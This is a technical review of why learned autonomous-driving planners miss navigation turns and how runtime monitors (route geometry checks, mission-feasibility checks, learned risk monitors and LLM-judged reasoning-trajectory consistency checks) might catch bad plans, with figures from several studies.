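DrivoR responds to the command mainly at low speed, probably because the human drivers in its training data had usually slowed down before they turned. Its median speed on reaching the junctions where it missed the turn was 8.6 metres per second (31 km/h). For 110 of these missed turns, the team changed the speed reported to the planner to 2 metres per second without slowing the car. DrivoR then turned in 63 cases and passed 33. When the team instead raised the reported speed by the same amount, DrivoR passed one.

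### Checking each explanation against a placebo

A change that fixes a failed turn may have worked by luck. On 23% to 41% of the HUGSIM turns, most planners passed from some starts and failed from slightly different ones. Gao and his colleagues therefore compared each proposed fix with a placebo, a small change that should not help, such as moving the start by 5 centimetres or delivering the route points 0.2 seconds later.

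| Change to a failed turn | Planner, simulator | Rescued by the change | Rescued by the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command given 40 metres before the junction | DrivoR, HUGSIM | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Same | UniAD, HUGSIM | 0 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| Route points placed on the human driver's path | garage, AlpaSim | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| New plan at every simulator step | garage, AlpaSim | 3 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
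| Same | WA-JEPA, AlpaSim | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Entry speed capped at the human driver's | Team's own planner, Odyssey | 5 of 17 | 1 of 20 |
| Same | DrivoR, Odyssey | 1 of 7 | 1 of 8 |

Better route points fixed six of garage's twelve failed turns, only two more than the placebo. The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from earlier commands or better navigation data, but neither explains most of the failures. Gao and his colleagues do not rule out entry speed as a cause.

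Rotating each plan to correct the car's heading error relative to the human driver's path worked much better. These rotations, typically of less than two degrees, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction fixed three. In the turns that were fixed, the planner was steering toward the right road but corrected the car's heading too little inside the junction. A route check that only identifies which road the car is heading for could miss such a failure until the car was about to leave the road.

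The correction relied on knowing the human driver's path, so it can help diagnose errors, but a car could not use it. It is also of little use for understanding planners like WA-JEPA that miss turns mostly because they ignore the command.

### Harmless and dangerous departures

A missed turn adds only a few minutes to the trip if the car continues in a lane that allows it. It becomes dangerous if the planner reacts late and swerves across a lane, turns from the wrong lane or enters a road against the traffic.

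Following the command can also be dangerous. When Hua and his colleagues gave Transfuser the command "turn right" at a roundabout where the recorded driver went left, it planned a right turn against the traffic. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) shows a road that bends left before a right turn. The command "turn right" came too early, and the planner SparseDrive followed it into the lane divider. In an example from *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a planner given the ambiguous command "go straight" at a fork headed for the area between the branches. These single examples show that such plans occur, but not how often.

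None of these studies reports what share of departures is dangerous, but the averages in the study by Wu and his colleagues allow a rough comparison between plans that ignored their commands and plans that followed them. The study reports the average PDM score both with and without counting every plan that ignored its command as zero. For Hydra-MDP, counting them as zero lowers the average from 91.4 to 63.8, so these plans contributed 27.6 points. They made up 30.4% of the total, so they averaged about 91, almost the same as the 92 for plans that followed their commands. For Transfuser, the same calculation gives about 74 for plans that ignored their commands and 88 for plans that followed them.

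Most of Hydra-MDP's departures therefore looked safe, while Transfuser's were noticeably worse. But the score covers only four seconds, and its formula has no term for driving on the wrong side of the road, so a plan that entered an empty oncoming lane could lose few or no points.

Gao and his colleagues measured driving direction on NAVSIM's turn samples. Between 0.8% and 5.2% of the plans from four released planners failed that test, compared with 0.4% for the human drivers. Some of the failed plans may still have followed the correct route, for example if the car cut a corner through the oncoming lane. In the closed-loop tests, the category "did not take the turn" includes both cars that went straight and cars that turned the wrong way, and does not record whether the car was in anyone's path.

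Turning from the wrong lane is also hard to count, because the turn test allows a car to cross lane markings. A separate count on Odyssey suggests that planners often fail to get into the correct lane. Where the route required a lane change before a junction, garage changed lanes cleanly in 7 of 19 cases and DrivoR in 2 of 32.

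## Can a monitor check each plan against the route before the car acts?

Suppose a route turns left at a junction along an arc with a radius of 10 metres, and the planned trajectory goes straight on at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The centre of the arc lies 10 metres to the left of the point where the turn begins. After t seconds, the plan is 5t metres straight ahead of that point, so its distance from the route, d, and its heading error, θ, are

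$$d = \sqrt{10^2 + (5t)^2} - 10, \qquad \theta = \arctan\frac{5t}{10}$$

| Time after the turn begins | Distance from the route | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.3 m | 14° |
| 1 second | 1.2 m | 27° |
| 2 seconds | 4.1 m | 45° |
| 3 seconds | 8.0 m | 56° |

Both measures compare the plan with the nearest point on the route, because a route doesn't specify when the car should reach each point. If the monitor compared the plan with where the car should be at each moment, a car that slowed down for a pedestrian would seem to have left its route.

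### Horizon and tolerance

An engineer has to decide how far ahead the monitor looks (the horizon) and how large an error it allows (the tolerance). With a tolerance of 1.5 metres, the straight plan fails the check 5.7 metres past the start of the turn. A monitor that checked only the car's current position would not raise the alarm until the car reached that point, when it would already be in the junction.

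Checking the trajectory gives an earlier warning. At 5 metres per second, a 6.4-second trajectory like Alpamayo's covers 32 metres, so the error becomes visible when the car is 26 metres before the turn. With a three-second trajectory, the error becomes visible about nine metres before the turn. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs about three metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act.

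The far end of a trajectory is the part the planner is most likely to revise before the car gets there, so a monitor could wait until several successive plans contain the same error. At ten plans a second, waiting for five takes about half a second, in which a car moving at 5 m/s travels 2.5 metres. If the plans stop before the junction, the check raises no alarm until the planner selects an exit.

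Tolerances in use vary widely. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, which sets the rules for a competition in a driving simulator, ends a run when the car is more than 30 metres from its route. That limit is for scoring, and it would not catch the straight plan in this example, which is only 23.5 metres off the route after 6.4 seconds. A tolerance of 0.3 metres flags the plan half a second into the turn, but it also flags a lot of normal driving.

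### Why a parked car can set off the check

A car that moves 1.5 metres to the left to pass a parked van is farther from its route than the straight plan is after one second. A monitor that measures only distance therefore can't allow the car to pass the van and also catch the straight plan after one second.

Heading helps to distinguish passing the van from missing the turn. If the car moves over gradually along 15 metres of road, its heading differs from the route's by at most about nine degrees. When the straight plan is 1.5 metres off the route, its heading error is 30 degrees. A monitor that raised an alarm only when both the distance and heading errors were large would let the car pass the van and still catch the missed turn. But it would miss a car that took the wrong branch of a narrow fork or stayed in a parallel lane leading somewhere else.

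A monitor could also allow brief departures. NAVSIM v2, the successor to the benchmark of recorded drives, does this in its lane-keeping test. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the default limits are half a metre from the centre of the lane for two seconds. Passing a van can easily take longer. A car that stays beyond the half-metre limit for 15 metres at 5 metres per second is over it for three seconds. The benchmark also switches the test off at junctions because, as *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains, the centre lines there may be unreliable. A monitor with the same exemption would be inactive at junctions, where cars take wrong turns.

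In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, which introduced NAVSIM v2, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) dealt with these false alarms by ignoring a violation if the recorded human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for example by briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. They warn that this could hide important failures, since human driving is not always safe. A monitor can't use this method on the road, because there is no recorded driver to compare the car with.

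The tolerance could instead depend on the place. *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a robot with wheeled legs whose stored route includes a corridor and marks where the robot may detour. On stairs, it must stay on the stored line. Elsewhere it may move sideways, but it has to be back on the line within the last metre before the next goal. A car's route could allow a wide corridor along a street with parked cars and a narrow one at the mouth of each exit. Someone would have to draw those corridors and keep them up to date.

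### How accurate is the reference?

A tight tolerance makes sense only if the route is accurate. *Utilizing Navigation Paths to Generate Target Points* (2024) took routes from Google Maps for the recorded drives in nuScenes. These routes were accurate only to within metres and could lie well away from the path the car had driven, so the planner used only their direction.

Map errors affect direction too. If the map places the 10-metre turn three metres too early, a correct plan begins the turn about 17 degrees off the mapped heading and ends it three metres to the side of the mapped exit.

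The car could work out the lanes from its cameras instead. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) measured the accuracy of LaneSegNet, a network that does this. Within 25 metres of the car, the lanes it drew were off by half a metre on average, not counting lanes it missed entirely. A tolerance of 0.3 metres would be far too strict for a map with errors that large.

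A monitor that has only the navigation command needs a rule for deciding whether a plan counts as a left turn. Researchers already use such a rule to create commands for nuScenes, which has no navigation data. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), the command is "left" or "right" if the recorded car moves more than two metres to that side within three seconds, and "straight" otherwise. Applied to a plan, this rule easily distinguishes the left turn in the example from the straight trajectory. At 54 km/h, however, it also counts most lane changes and any bend with a radius under about 500 metres as turns. A command check would need a lane map to avoid these mistakes.

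### Route checks in working software

Dehler, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services*, built a geometric route check for a car that receives its trajectories from a remote computer. An attacker could tamper with those trajectories, so the car checks each one before following it. If any point is more than 0.3 metres from the reference path, the car tests whether that point is also outside the path's boundaries. If it is, the car rejects the trajectory and switches to its own planner. The car can therefore move over by more than 0.3 metres for an obstacle, as long as the trajectory stays within the boundaries.

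The team tested the check in simulation by giving the remote planner the wrong map, so it planned for a different route. The car left its route and drove off the streets on several runs without the check, but with the check it stopped using the remote planner before anything went wrong.

In four further simulations, with up to 30 other vehicles and random attacks of several types, the route check examined 582 trajectories and rejected three. Collision checks on the trajectories that passed raised another 16 alarms, and no attack succeeded. Dehler and colleagues don't report how many of the 582 trajectories were on the wrong route, so the route check's recall and precision are unknown. Running all the safety checks only slightly increased the processor use of the software that managed the remote services, from 2.13% to 2.3% of one core.

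Their remote planner was an optimiser that follows whatever path it receives, so with the wrong map it follows the wrong route accurately and soon crosses a boundary. The slight steering errors that Gao and his colleagues found in learned planners might not take the car across a boundary until late in the turn.

The Autoware Foundation's *Lane Departure Checker*, part of an open-source driving system, checks ten times a second whether the car's outline is about to leave the lane. It enlarges the outline to allow for uncertainty about the car's position. By default, neighbouring and oncoming lanes are outside the permitted area, so passing a parked van could trigger a warning. An engineer can permit the oncoming lane, but then the checker would presumably also accept a car that kept driving there.

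Judging by its settings, the checker appears to check the plan only over the distance the car needs to stop. With the default delay of 1.3 seconds and deceleration of 2.8 m/s², that distance is 11 metres at 5 m/s and about 53 metres at 50 km/h. This leaves the car just enough room to stop before it departs from the lane, and excludes the less certain part of the plan beyond that distance.

Autoware's last check before a trajectory reaches the steering and brakes receives the route as an input, but the tests listed in the Autoware Foundation's *Planning Validator* cover the trajectory's age and shape, collisions at junctions, and collisions with vehicles behind. The shape test looks for problems such as invalid numbers, gaps between points, and turns too sharp for the vehicle, according to the Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Checker*. A smooth right turn into an empty road would pass all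 of these tests, even if the route went left. By default, the validator passes on an invalid trajectory unchanged and only reports the fault.

A monitor could also accept or reject plans by their overall score. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that rejects plans below a minimum PDM score. If none of the planner's own proposals reaches the minimum, the system tries recovery manoeuvres, and it brakes if none of those reaches it either. This stops a wrong turn only if the minimum is high enough, because a plan that takes a wrong turn loses only some of its points.

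### Can the car still complete its mission?

A geometric check treats every departure from the route alike, whether it delays the passengers by a minute or makes the destination unreachable. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Chieh Tsai and Salim Hariri instead test whether the car could still complete its trip after carrying out a command.

They define a mission by its required checkpoints, its goal region, the restricted regions the car must not enter, and the remaining fuel budget. A state of the car is admissible only if it passes two tests:

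- The vehicle is safe: its distance to a collision, its time to collision and its margin to the edge of the road are all above set minimums.
- The mission is feasible: the car can still visit the checkpoints and reach the goal within the budget, without entering a restricted region.

Before the car carries out a command, such as a new target lane and speed, the monitor predicts what would happen if the car followed it. It calculates the car's next state, updates the mission's progress and applies both tests. It repeats this up to a fixed number of steps. The car carries out the command only if every predicted state passes both tests. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command, and the car follows its lane and slows down.

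In the junction example, this monitor would reject Plan 3, the wrong turn into an empty road, only if the car skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted region or could no longer reach the goal within its budget.

To test the monitor, Tsai and Hariri added missions to highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, and injected faults into the commands of a rule-based planner. Some faults made the car approach a checkpoint late, take an inefficient detour or miss the checkpoint. Others took it close to a restricted region or through it. A third group delayed the car, in the worst cases too long for it to finish within the budget. The faults began near the places where they would matter most, such as the edge of a restricted region, and either lasted for the rest of the run or partly cleared.

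The team ran each method 108 times, with the same traffic, layouts and faults.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs entering a restricted region | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Mission monitor, present state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 30.3 |
| Vehicle-safety monitor with look-ahead | 0.48 | 0 | 0.31 | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 | 49.6 |
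| Simplex-style safety monitor | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mission monitor with look-ahead | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The car with the look-ahead mission monitor completed about 31 more missions than the car with no monitor. The margin of error was about 0.08 for its success rate and 0.09 for the others, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, and results from such similar runs may vary less than results from new missions would.

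The monitor that checked only the car's present state detected 41% of the faults and triggered about 30 fallbacks per run, but the car completed no more missions with it than without a monitor. The car often could not recover once its state had broken a mission rule.

The three vehicle-safety methods scored zero because they receive no information about checkpoints, restricted regions or budgets, so they cannot report a mission fault however well they work. Their zeros confirm that a proximity monitor doesn't also detect mission faults, but they don't show how hard those faults are to detect.

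### How far ahead should the mission monitor look?

Tsai and Hariri repeated the test with different numbers of predicted steps. They also ran missions without faults to count false rejections, meaning feasible commands that the monitor rejected.

| Steps ahead | Missions completed despite faults | Faults detected | Fallbacks per run | Feasible commands rejected, no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
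| 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 2% |

Looking one step ahead gave the highest detection rate and the fewest completed missions. This is probably because a monitor with a short look-ahead lets the car get into unsafe situations and then detects them repeatedly, while a longer look-ahead keeps the car out of them. A high detection rate is therefore poor evidence that a monitor is useful. The study evidently counted detection differently here than in the main comparison, where the rate was 0.59.

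Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps as the best compromise, but in their results eight steps did at least as well. Eight steps had the same success rate as six steps, and a quarter of the false-rejection rate of four steps. The success rates and fallback counts in the fault-free missions are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that the team ran only six missions per setting. With so few runs, the drop in false rejections from 11% to 2% could be chance. At a false-rejection rate of 8%, a monitor that checked one feasible command a second would refuse one about every 12 seconds.

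### Learned commands and failed runs

The main tests used a rule-based planner. A smaller pilot, with 36 runs per method, also tested a neural network that had learned highway driving by trial and error. The network's success rate was 0.28 alone, 0.25 with the Simplex-style monitor and 0.75 with the mission monitor, which detected 89% of the faults. The mission monitor's success rate in the pilot was also 0.75 with the rule-based planner.

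This network is much simpler than a learned planner such as Alpamayo. It chooses one of five actions (change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing), and the team didn't retrain it for missions. An end-to-end planner outputs a trajectory, so a monitor would have to determine which lane or road the trajectory enters before it could check whether the mission was still feasible.

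Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 failed runs with the mission monitor. The fallback had started in all 30 but did not prevent the failure. Traffic was dense in 21 of them, and in nine the monitor had detected the mission fault late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car's limited ability to recover was the main weakness, more than fault detection. The fallback, lane following at a lower speed, can't bring a car back to a checkpoint it has passed.

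In 24 of the 30 runs, however, the car also violated the vehicle safety limits. Those 24 are 22% of all 108 runs, even though the monitor was supposed to check vehicle safety as well. The comparison between methods doesn't include this count for the other methods, so we can't tell whether the mission monitor made driving safer, more dangerous or neither. Slowing down in dense traffic could plausibly contribute to a collision.

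The number of runs in which the car entered a restricted region is also unclear. A rate of 0.15 corresponds to about 16 runs, but the failure analysis lists only six. Either the car entered a restricted region in some runs that counted as successes, or the analysis recorded only the main cause of each failure.

The monitor checks for problems with checkpoints, restricted regions and the budget, and the injected faults fall almost exactly into these categories. A planner on the road can fail in other ways, such as turning from the wrong lane. The simulator has no camera images to misread, and predicting the next few steps is much easier there than in a city. The monitor also depends on accurate mission data, so it would miss a closed road that nobody had marked as restricted.

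A failed mission does not necessarily put anyone in danger. A car that runs out of budget is late or stranded, while one that enters a restricted region might be driving into a building site, but the success rate counts both as failures. The study shows that a monitor can reject some commands that collision checks accept, and that it has to look ahead for this to help. The study does not show how many accidents this would prevent.

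### Can a monitor learn to recognise a bad plan?

Writing down a mission or a tolerance by hand is laborious, but a small network can be trained on examples of good and bad plans instead. Xiong and colleagues gave their collision monitor access to the planner's internal signals. Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs such access.

Advani's team used VAD, an end-to-end planner, on the nuScenes dataset. VAD produces a trajectory for each possible command. Hua and colleagues explain that it then selects the one that matches the command it has received. Advani's team trained one small network on 512 numbers from inside VAD and another on only 24 numbers describing the selected trajectory, the command and the car's own motion. Each network had to predict whether the plan would fail under a given definition of failure. Most of these definitions compared the plan with the path the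 human driver took over the next three seconds.

Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad plan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What counts as a failed plan | Planner's internals | Trajectory, command and motion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
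| More than 1 m to the side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading differs by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Touches the road boundary when the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Monitors using the 24 visible numbers did as well as or better than those using the planner's internals, and adding the internals did not improve results by a statistically clear margin. A monitor that needs only the planner's inputs and outputs is easier to keep independent, and it could work with planners whose internals the manufacturer keeps secret. The team tried only small networks on one planner, so a more elaborate monitor might still benefit from the internals.

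Internal signals could also be useful before there is a finished trajectory to check. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) studies planners that, like Alpamayo, refine several random candidates step by step, and examines whether a probe can judge a candidate's quality before the last step.

In one test, Advani and his colleagues rejected the riskiest fifth of the plans. They counted a plan as a failure if it was more than two metres off on average or caused a collision that the human had avoided. Of all the plans, 31.4% failed. The failure rate among accepted plans fell to 17.1% using the visible inputs and to 20.0% using the internals. For the visible inputs, this works out to a recall of about 57% and a precision of about 89%.

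Most of the "failures" counted in that high precision were probably harmless, because a plan to drive slightly faster or slower than the human soon ends up two metres ahead or behind. After three seconds, 79% of plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human, while only about 32% were more than a metre to the side.

The monitors did worst on strongly curved paths, the plans that matter most to a route check. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well just by telling turns from straight roads. A network that received only the command, not the plan, reached an AUROC of 0.795 on heading errors. On strongly curved paths alone, every monitor was close to guessing. For sideways errors, the best AUROC on these paths was about 0.70, although more than half of the plans failed.

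The commands in nuScenes may also have helped the monitor, because they come from the recorded car's future path and so contain information about the path against which the monitor checks the plan. A real navigation system has no access to the path a human driver would take, so the same monitor might do worse on the road.

The trained monitor can therefore identify when a planner is likely to deviate from human driving, but it can hardly distinguish good plans from bad ones in a sharp turn. The geometric check works better in sharper turns because a wrong plan separates from the route faster, but it needs an accurate lane map and a correct route.

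## Can the planner's own stated reasoning serve as the reference?

A route check can't show why a car has moved 1.5 metres to the left, because the route doesn't include obstacles such as parked vans. A vision-language-action (VLA) planner may state the reason in text, such as "nudge left to pass the van". If it outputs "keep lane" with the same trajectory, either the text or the trajectory is wrong. A reasoning check looks for such mismatches, and doesn't require anyone to draw corridors or list checkpoints in advance.

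In *Drive the Thoughts*, Tian Yu, Lu Feng and Sebastian Elbaum tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the planner in AlpaSim and collected 150 pairs, each with a short written explanation and the 6.4-second trajectory that followed it. They picked the pairs to cover as many kinds of scene and manoeuvre as possible, so the rates they found are not estimates of the rates in ordinary driving.

### How often is the text good enough to check against?

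Yu and colleagues accepted a text as a reference only if its claims about the scene were true and visible in the camera images, its manoeuvre was safe, and the claims justified the manoeuvre. Fifty of the 150 texts failed. In 43 of them, claims about the scene were wrong or unsupported by the images. One text, for example, gave a lead vehicle as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Seven texts proposed an unsafe manoeuvre, such as nudging left towards an oncoming car, and six were incoherent. Six of the 50 failed in two of these ways.

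| Stated decision | Usable texts |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Look for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Speed up to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The texts were mostly right about routine driving and mostly wrong about lane changes, yielding and overtaking, where a mistake is more likely to matter. Only 11 of the 25 texts that gave the route as a reason were usable. The planner received the same prompt in every scene, so it probably had no route to base these reasons on. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a reasoning check would work when the planner receives real navigation instructions.

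Of the 100 trajectories with a usable text, 26 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. A trajectory counted as a mismatch if, for example, it stayed in its lane when the text described a lane change, or only slowed down when the text described a complete stop. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories (27%) were unsafe, including one that turned left into the kerb. Of the 74 trajectories that matched their text, two (3%) were unsafe.

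Yu and colleagues tested their monitors only on the 100 pairs with usable texts, which people had selected by hand. Nobody can make that selection for a car on the road. The excluded pairs contained eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories. A perfect reasoning check could have caught seven of the 17 by comparing the trajectory with a sound text. For the eight excluded trajectories, the check would have relied on a faulty text whether or not it raised an alarm.

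One researcher labelled most of the pairs alone. A second independently labelled ten of the pairs and agreed with the first on nine of the ten texts and all ten trajectories. This is encouraging, but ten pairs is a small sample.

### Three ways to compare words with coordinates

The simplest of the three monitors matches labels. A dictionary of 200 phrases converts the planner's stated reasoning into standard actions such as "lane change left", and a second program derives actions from the trajectory's speed, acceleration and curvature. The monitor raises an alarm unless every stated action appears in the trajectory, in the same order. This works only if the dictionary contains the phrases the planner uses, and "move over", "merge right" and "position for the upcoming turn" can all describe the same manoeuvre.

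The second monitor replaces the dictionary with a judge, usually a large language model. The judge receives the text and one point of the trajectory every 0.8 seconds. Each point gives the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration. The judge rates how well the text matches the trajectory from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear match), and a rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

Raw positions are misleading on bends, however, because they show sideways movement relative to the car's initial heading. At 36 km/h, a 6.4-second trajectory covers 64 metres. Over that distance, a gentle bend with a radius of 300 metres shifts the lane about 6.8 metres to the side, almost two lane widths, so a car that follows the bend can look as if it is changing lanes.

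The third monitor, which Yu and colleagues call lane-aware, adds a detailed map. The monitor lists the lanes the car could follow from its current position and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the trajectory. The judge also receives the trajectory's distance from the centre of that lane at each point, and the change in direction of both the lane and the trajectory.

In one scene, the planner's stated reasoning was to nudge left because a rubbish bin was sticking out into the lane. Because the road bent to the right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Relative to the lane, however, it shifted 1.5 metres to the left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the raw-position monitor raised a false alarm and the lane-aware monitor accepted the plan.

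The monitor picks the lane that best fits the trajectory, so if a car announced a left turn and then turned right, the distances alone could show no error. The judge can still detect the error from the raw positions and the change in direction. But this monitor uses the lane only to measure the trajectory, whereas a route check uses it as the path the car is supposed to take.

### How well the three monitors find mismatches

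Yu and colleagues summarised each monitor's performance with the F1 score, which is high only if both precision and recall are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the following table, recall and precision refer to the 26 mismatches, whether or not the plan was unsafe. Besides Opus 5.5, the judges were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large model with published weights; Qwen3.5-4B, a small one that runs on a single graphics processor; and Jev 1.14, which gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The team ran each combination of monitor and judge three times and reported the run with the middle F1 score.

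| Monitor | Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | None | 35% | 41% | 0.38 |
| Raw positions | Jev | 81% | 43% | 0.56 |
| Raw positions | Qwen | 85% | 44% | 0.58 |
| Raw positions | Opus | 69% | 55% | 0.61 |
| Raw positions | DeepSeek | 73% | 54% | 0.62 |
| Lane-aware | Jev | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen | 88% | 59% | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek | 81% | 75% | 0.78 |
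| Lane-aware | Opus | 81% | 84% | 0.82 |

Label matching did slightly worse than a monitor that raised an alarm on every pair, which would have a precision of 26%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.41. With lane data, the small Qwen model did better than Opus did without it. Most of the improvement from lane data came from fewer false alarms. With Opus as the judge, alarms on matching pairs fell from 15 to 4, while the mismatches it found rose only from 18 to 21.

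The lane-aware monitor also used adapted instructions and worked examples, so the lane data may not account for the whole gain. The map came from the simulator, and lanes inferred from a car's cameras would be less accurate. The half-metre average error that Advani and colleagues measured could hide a small nudge, though probably not one of 1.5 metres.

Some of the remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. The Qwen judge rejected a plan to stop because the nearly stationary car was still moving at 0.02 to 0.06 metres per second. Other errors arose because the judge receives no information about other vehicles. It therefore can't check a claim such as "keep distance to the lead vehicle", whereas a proximity monitor measures that distance. In one such case, Qwen raised an alarm because the car sped up from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second, although the human labellers considered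 the plan safe and consistent with its text.

### Does a reasoning check find more unsafe plans than a headway monitor?

The same experiment provides the most direct comparison between the two kinds of monitor. Yu and colleagues built a proximity monitor based on the two-second headway rule, but it checks a region of road instead of measuring the gap to the car in front. The region starts at the front bumper and extends as far as the car travels in two seconds at its current speed. It widens by up to six metres on each side, the distance a car accelerating sideways at 3 m/s² would move in that time. The monitor raises an alarm if any other road user's outline overlaps the region.

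They also adapted SelfOracle, a neural network trained to reproduce ordinary camera images. It raises an alarm when it reproduces an image badly, which suggests the scene is unfamiliar.

Of the 100 plans with usable texts, nine were unsafe and 91 were safe. To get more unsafe plans, the team ran the planner in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and picked out 15 more unsafe plans with usable texts. Ten of the 15 did not match their text. This second set has no safe plans, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

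| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | False alarms on 91 safe plans | Unsafe plans flagged in the second set, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second headway region | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| SelfOracle, better version on the first set | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Label matching | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Raw positions, Opus | 5 | 28 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Opus | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Lane-aware, Qwen | 7 | 32 | 8 |
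| Lane-aware, Jev | 7 | 38 | 10 |

The lane-aware monitor flagged more unsafe plans than the headway monitor with every judge, but the samples are too small to show which is better. If the monitors were equally good, a gap as large as seven of nine plans against four of nine would arise by chance about a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.33, treating the two counts as independent). With the second set added and Opus as the judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged 14 of 24 unsafe plans and the headway monitor flagged eight, a difference that could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15).

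The evidence for a difference in false alarms is stronger. With Opus, the best of the four judges, the reasoning check raised 18 false alarms out of a possible 91, compared with 33 for the headway monitor (p ≈ 0.02 on the same test). But with Jev it raised more false alarms than the headway monitor, and even with Opus only 28% of its alarms concerned an unsafe plan.

A better judge would hardly improve these figures. If the monitor had agreed with the human labels on every pair, it would have flagged the same seven unsafe plans and raised 19 false alarms on harmless mismatches. The other two unsafe plans matched their texts, which can happen when the stated manoeuvre is sound but the trajectory carries it out badly. For example, a plan might change lanes as announced but cut too close to another car, which a proximity monitor could catch.

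The second set contained five such plans. The judges raised at most two alarms on them, which Yu and colleagues do not count as detections because there was no mismatch to detect. The labels for this set are also less certain, because the two annotators initially agreed on whether the text was usable in only 13 of 19 candidate pairs. They kept 15 pairs after discussing the disagreements.

The headway monitor was a weak baseline. At 50 km/h, its region is 28 metres long and about 14 metres wide at the far end, enough to cover four lanes. In a town, it would often contain parked cars and oncoming traffic, which probably explains many of the 33 false alarms. The region depends on the car's current speed and heading, not on its planned trajectory. The monitor therefore can't distinguish a plan to brake from a plan to speed up, and it raises no alarm for a plan that would hit a kerb on an empty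 road.

A plan-collision check, which follows the trajectory itself, might do better on both counts. Yu and colleagues describe their comparison monitors as simple reference points. They could not test some more advanced monitors because AlpaSim does not provide the traffic-light states and physical boundaries those monitors need.

### Speed, thresholds and repeated alarms

Alpamayo can produce a new plan about every 0.1 seconds. Label matching took 0.002 seconds per plan. With the lane-aware monitor, the median time was 0.10 seconds for Jev, 3.75 seconds for DeepSeek and 30.5 seconds for Qwen. A car at 50 km/h would travel 52 metres before DeepSeek answered, and Qwen's answer came after the 6.4-second trajectory had ended. DeepSeek and Qwen spent most of that time generating text before their answers, which Jev does not do.

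The team did not time Opus, the most accurate judge, because they sent its queries in batches. Jev, the only judge close to the planner's speed, raised false alarms on 42% of safe plans. All reported times exclude preparing the lane data, and those for Jev and DeepSeek include sending the query over a network.

When the lane-aware monitor raised an alarm only at the lowest rating, 1, its precision was 77% to 88%, but it found only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. When it raised alarms at ratings of 4 or below, it found at least 92% of them, but its precision fell to between 30% and 45%. Yu and colleagues suggest the strict setting for major responses such as a fallback, and the lenient one for minor responses such as saving the plan for later review.

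Requiring repeated alarms works similarly. The team tried this with Qwen on 92 pairs for which they had the four preceding plans.

| Alarm rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 58% | 88% |
| Two in a row | 88% | 60% |
| Three in a row | 85% | 44% |
| Two of the last three | 54% | 76% |
| Three of the last five | 47% | 68% |

Requiring two alarms in a row removed nearly all the false alarms but also missed ten of the 25 mismatches. Some of the ten may have been new errors absent from the preceding plan, and others may reflect an inconsistent judge. Nobody labelled the earlier plans, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The team didn't let any alarm affect the driving.

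### Does the written reasoning steer the car?

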